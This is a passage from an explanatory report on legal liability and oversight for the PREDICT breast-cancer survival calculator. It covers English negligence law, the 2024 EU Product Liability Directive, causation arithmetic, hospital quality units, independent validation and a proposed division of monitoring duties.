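Clinicians should answer for choosing suitable patients, entering their details correctly, allowing for what the model leaves out and explaining the result. Developers and whoever has access to thousands of patient outcomes should answer for the model's calibration.

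### Negligence

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. The rules differ between countries. In England, a patient who sues her doctor must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a responsible body of doctors in that field, and that this caused her injury. Judges can reject a common practice if it has no logical basis. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors must also tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives.

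A doctor who follows a tool that NICE recommends, for a patient it covers, would usually meet this standard even if the prediction turned out wrong. The doctor would be in a weaker position after using the tool for a man, mistyping the tumour's size or ignoring a published warning. The standard also rises as knowledge spreads. Few doctors could have known the size of the error in older Dutch women before Wolbink and colleagues published their study in August 2026. A doctor who quotes the same figures without any caution to a frail woman of 80 in 2028 will find that harder to defend.

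Doctors may depart from the tool's result, since it only informs their advice. They should write down why, because a court will see the prediction in the notes and ask why they didn't follow it.

Court rulings on calculators like PREDICT seem to be rare, so lawyers mostly reason from general principles. An experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), gives some idea of how lay people might decide. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. When the system had advised standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. When it had advised unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce doctors' judged liability.

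The participants read short scenarios and did not sit through a trial. But if real jurors think the same way, doctors have a legal reason to follow a tool whenever it agrees with usual practice, whether or not the tool is accurate.

### Product liability for software

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it took all reasonable care. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the EU's 1985 rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those rules and states that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a website.

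The new rules cover products released after 8 December 2026, but not every country is ready. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished adopting the rules. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. As of 4 December, Austria's draft had not yet become a government bill. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but they do not apply in Great Britain.

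The directive covers even tools that a supplier gives away as part of its business, but it exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. To qualify, the source code must be open, and anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute it.

| Case | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish the code without any commercial activity | Exempt; source code alone is not a product |
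| A university runs a free website and charges companies for licences | Unclear |
| A company sells an app that contains the algorithm | Covered; the company answers even for faults in free code it built in |
| A hospital builds a copy for its own patients | Possibly covered, since "manufacturer" includes those who make a product for their own use |
| Someone substantially changes the tool and offers it to others | Covered, as the manufacturer of the changed tool |

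It is unclear whether the rules cover PREDICT's free website. They normally don't cover non-profit organisations that supply open-source software, but companies pay to license PREDICT's algorithm, and its developer receives part of the fees. A court would have to decide whether the free site is part of that business. An organisation that puts its name or logo on the site could also count as a manufacturer if it appears to be presenting the product as its own.

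Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if they still control the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". The preamble discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity issue, so courts will have to decide whether the phrase also covers an outdated survival model.

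A substantial update counts as a new product. Version 3.1 went online in 2024, so the 1985 rules still govern it, but a version released in 2027 could fall under the new ones. Like the transitional rules in device law, this gives developers another reason to delay updates. But under the directive, releasing a better version does not in itself make the old one defective, so developers who correct an error do not automatically admit liability for it.

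A manufacturer cannot use a website notice to exclude liability to an injured patient, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if someone else, such as the doctor, also contributed to the harm, so arguing that the clinician decides is no defence in these cases. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its EU representative, which may make it harder for a small British team to find a representative.

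### What a patient would have to prove

A patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. No court seems to have decided whether a calibration error of 7 points makes a product defective. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. An operator that neglected its duties under device law could therefore also find it harder to defend a compensation claim.

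The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what its own staff knew. This defence is hard to use once researchers have published a validation showing a large error. Countries that already exclude the defence may keep doing so, as Finland will according to Reed Smith, but any new exclusion must be limited to specific kinds of product.

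Causation is the greatest obstacle. Imagine that a faulty version understates the benefit of chemotherapy, and 1,000 women with an untreated ten-year risk of 15 per cent decline it as a result. About 150 of them die of breast cancer. If chemotherapy cuts the death rate by a quarter, only 115 would have died with it. The fault cost 35 lives, but nobody can tell which 35. For any one of the 150, the chance that chemotherapy would have kept her alive for ten years is

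35 ÷ 150 ≈ 23%

In an English negligence case, the family must usually show that the error more likely than not caused the death. On these figures, all 150 families could lose. A treatment that cuts the death rate by a quarter cannot push this chance above 25 per cent, whatever the woman's risk. (Chemotherapy might have postponed some of the other deaths, which could support a smaller claim.)

The directive helps patients somewhat by requiring a court to presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect. The court must also presume causation if the science makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a causal link is likely. But the manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, and could use the same arithmetic to do it.

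A woman would have a stronger case if she had chemotherapy because the tool overstated its benefit and the treatment then damaged her heart. Her doctors may be able to trace the damage to the drug, so she would mainly have to show that she would have refused it if she had seen the correct figure. Developers therefore face more legal pressure to avoid overstating benefits than to avoid understating them, although both errors harm patients.

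Claims also normally expire ten years after a product's release. If a woman uses a version released in January 2027 when she is treated in 2030, and her cancer returns in 2038, she is too late to claim unless a court applies the 25-year limit for injuries that are slow to appear. If the responsible organisation no longer exists by then, as has happened to two of the bodies behind PREDICT's website, countries may pay victims from a compensation scheme but do not have to. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to find or correct an error that affects many patients, and somebody has to do that work in advance.

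### Duties inside the hospital

Feng and colleagues propose that hospitals set up units to maintain the quality of their algorithms, modelled on existing teams that improve care. Clinicians, administrators, IT staff and biostatisticians would work together and stay in contact with developers and regulators. The unit would monitor each model's performance, tell users the latest results, and revise the model or suspend its use if its performance gets much worse.

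Quality teams separate ordinary chance variation from a change that has a specific cause. When they suspect a specific cause, they can draw a cause-and-effect diagram, with the problem at one end and possible explanations on branches. Suppose a hospital finds that PREDICT's average predicted risk for its patients has risen by a fifth. The branches might be:

- **Patients:** a pause in screening means that women arrive with larger tumours.
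- **Measurement:** the laboratory has changed its threshold for calling a tumour ER-positive.
- **Software:** staff have switched to another version of the website.

The unit could check the last explanation in minutes by entering a test patient with a known result. It could then call the laboratory before contacting the developers.

A hospital that treats 200 women a year sees too few deaths to measure PREDICT's calibration by itself. Its unit can still list every tool that staff consult, including websites outside the record system, save each prediction in the patient's notes, and send its data to a regional or national group with data on enough deaths to analyse. Small hospitals could share a unit.

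Each tool on the list needs a named clinical owner. For PREDICT, this would be a senior oncologist who decides which version and thresholds the department uses, receives the developers' notices and can stop the tool's use the same day. A committee can advise, but if a warning goes to ten people, each may assume another has dealt with it. The hospital should also name a deputy.

### Published code and independent testers

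PREDICT's developers have put its code on GitHub, a public website for sharing software. This let Wolbink and colleagues, none of whom develops PREDICT, test version 3.1 without asking permission. They reported that its poor calibration limits its usefulness in older women.

Publishing a tool's code has drawbacks. Outsiders can run the wrong version or prepare the data incorrectly, then blame the model. Anyone can also build a faulty copy. Patients and oncologists cannot judge from publication alone whether the tool works. The PHG Foundation (2023), a health policy think tank in Cambridge, argues that organisations pursuing transparency often release masses of information without considering who will read it. A public log in plain language would be more useful to most people. For each version, it could list the release date, changes, all validation results, known errors and withdrawal date.

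PREDICT's developer, Paul Pharoah, co-authored several of its validations, including the one by Verheul and colleagues. His involvement makes it more likely that researchers test the right version and enter the data as intended, and he learns about problems early. But he has a financial and professional interest in the result, and authors decide which subgroups to examine, how to fill gaps in the data, and whether to call an error slight or serious.

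The two studies differ noticeably in their wording. Verheul and colleagues conclude that version 3.1 is "generally well calibrated and suitable for clinical use" in the populations they studied, and describe mortality in Dutch women over 70 as "somewhat underestimated". The difference in wording does not prove bias, because Verheul and colleagues measured a smaller error in that age group and openly asked for better predictions for young women. Wolbink's team is not neutral either, because it has ties to a competing tool.

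A better arrangement would keep the developer's knowledge and remove the developer's influence over the conclusions:

1. A health service or research funder pays a group with no stake in any competing tool.
2. The group publishes its plan first, including the subgroups and the size of error it will treat as serious.
3. The developers supply the code and test patients, and answer technical questions in writing.
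4. The group analyses the data and writes the report without the developers as authors.
5. The developers can publish a reply alongside it, but cannot delay or change the report.

The group should also publish its script, so that others can find its mistakes.

### When an algorithm deserves trust

Spiegelhalter, whose team designed PREDICT's current website, follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in arguing that organisations should show that they are trustworthy and let people judge, rather than try to increase trust. In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), he separates claims made by an algorithm from claims made about it.

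When PREDICT's page gives a woman an 85 per cent chance of being alive in ten years, that prediction deserves trust if about 85 in 100 such women do survive that long. The university that published the statement that version 3.0 could reduce the need for chemotherapy in "up to 38%" of certain patients should answer for it. An accurate tool can come with exaggerated publicity, so both the tool's predictions and the claims made about it need checking.

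For evidence, Spiegelhalter suggests four phases modelled on drug development. The last column applies them to PREDICT.

| Phase | For a drug | For an algorithm | PREDICT so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First safety tests in people | Accuracy on test cases | Many validations on past records |
| 2 | Early tests of whether it works | Comparison with human experts, and user testing | User tests of the website |
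| 3 | Randomised trials | Controlled trials of its effect in practice | Apparently no randomised trial of its effect on survival |
| 4 | Surveillance after release | Monitoring in routine use | Occasional studies with no fixed schedule |

One of his examples shows why the third phase is necessary. Researchers randomly assigned 40 junior emergency doctors to four groups and followed more than 5,000 patients with acute abdominal pain. Some doctors worked as usual, some filled in a structured form with their first diagnosis, and others also got a computer's diagnosis, with or without feedback on their own performance. The program was right only 64 per cent of the time, and under half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis. It very rarely corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet admissions and operations for patients with non-specific pain fell by more than 45 per cent, apparently because the forms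 and computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. Nobody could have predicted this from the program's accuracy, and an accurate tool could equally have no effect or a harmful one.

Spiegelhalter also adopts O'Neill's idea of "intelligent openness", which requires information to be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. PREDICT offers explanations at five levels, so that patients can read only the first while statisticians continue to the last: a short verbal summary, numbers and graphs, a description of the methods, the mathematics and the code. For a woman of 80 to assess her own prediction, the results page would also have to show how accurate the tool has been for women her age in her country.

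### Who does what

No single law or contract assigns all the work of overseeing a tool used worldwide. The table proposes how to divide this work for PREDICT and gives a consequence for each task left undone.

| Task | Responsible party | Evidence that it was done | What follows if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the decisions that depend on the tool | Website host, with figures from licensees | A yearly count by country | Health services make further funding depend on it |
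| Test the tool in each country | National registry or independent group | Published O/E ratios, overall and for older and younger women | The results page states that nobody has tested the tool there |
| Check calibration every year | The same group, with code from the developers | A dated entry in the public log, even if nothing has changed | The guideline body reviews its recommendation |
| Decide whether an error needs correcting | Developers, with an outside statistician | Written reasons within three months | The independent group issues its own warning |
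| Release new versions and retire old ones | Developers and website host | Comparison of versions, release date and closing date in the log | Guideline bodies do not recommend the new version |
| Check embedded copies | Maker of each copy | Correct results for the test patients after every change | The developers withdraw the licence |
| Keep guidelines current | Guideline body | Version number, known limits and review date in the text | Hospitals issue their own notice and tell the body why |
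| List the tools in use and pass on warnings | Hospital unit and named clinical owner | The list, and the date on which the owner read each warning | The hospital suspends the tool until someone takes on the role |
| Use the tool for suitable patients and enter details correctly | Clinician | Entries, version and any adjustment in the patient's notes | The hospital reviews the case and tells the patient about any error |
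| Report serious faults and follow them up | Manufacturer reports; regulator follows up | A dated report and the regulator's reply | The regulator investigates and can have the tool switched off |
| Keep the service funded and staffed | Health services that recommend the tool | A three-year budget and a named deputy for the lead developer | The operators announce a closing date and a tested replacement |
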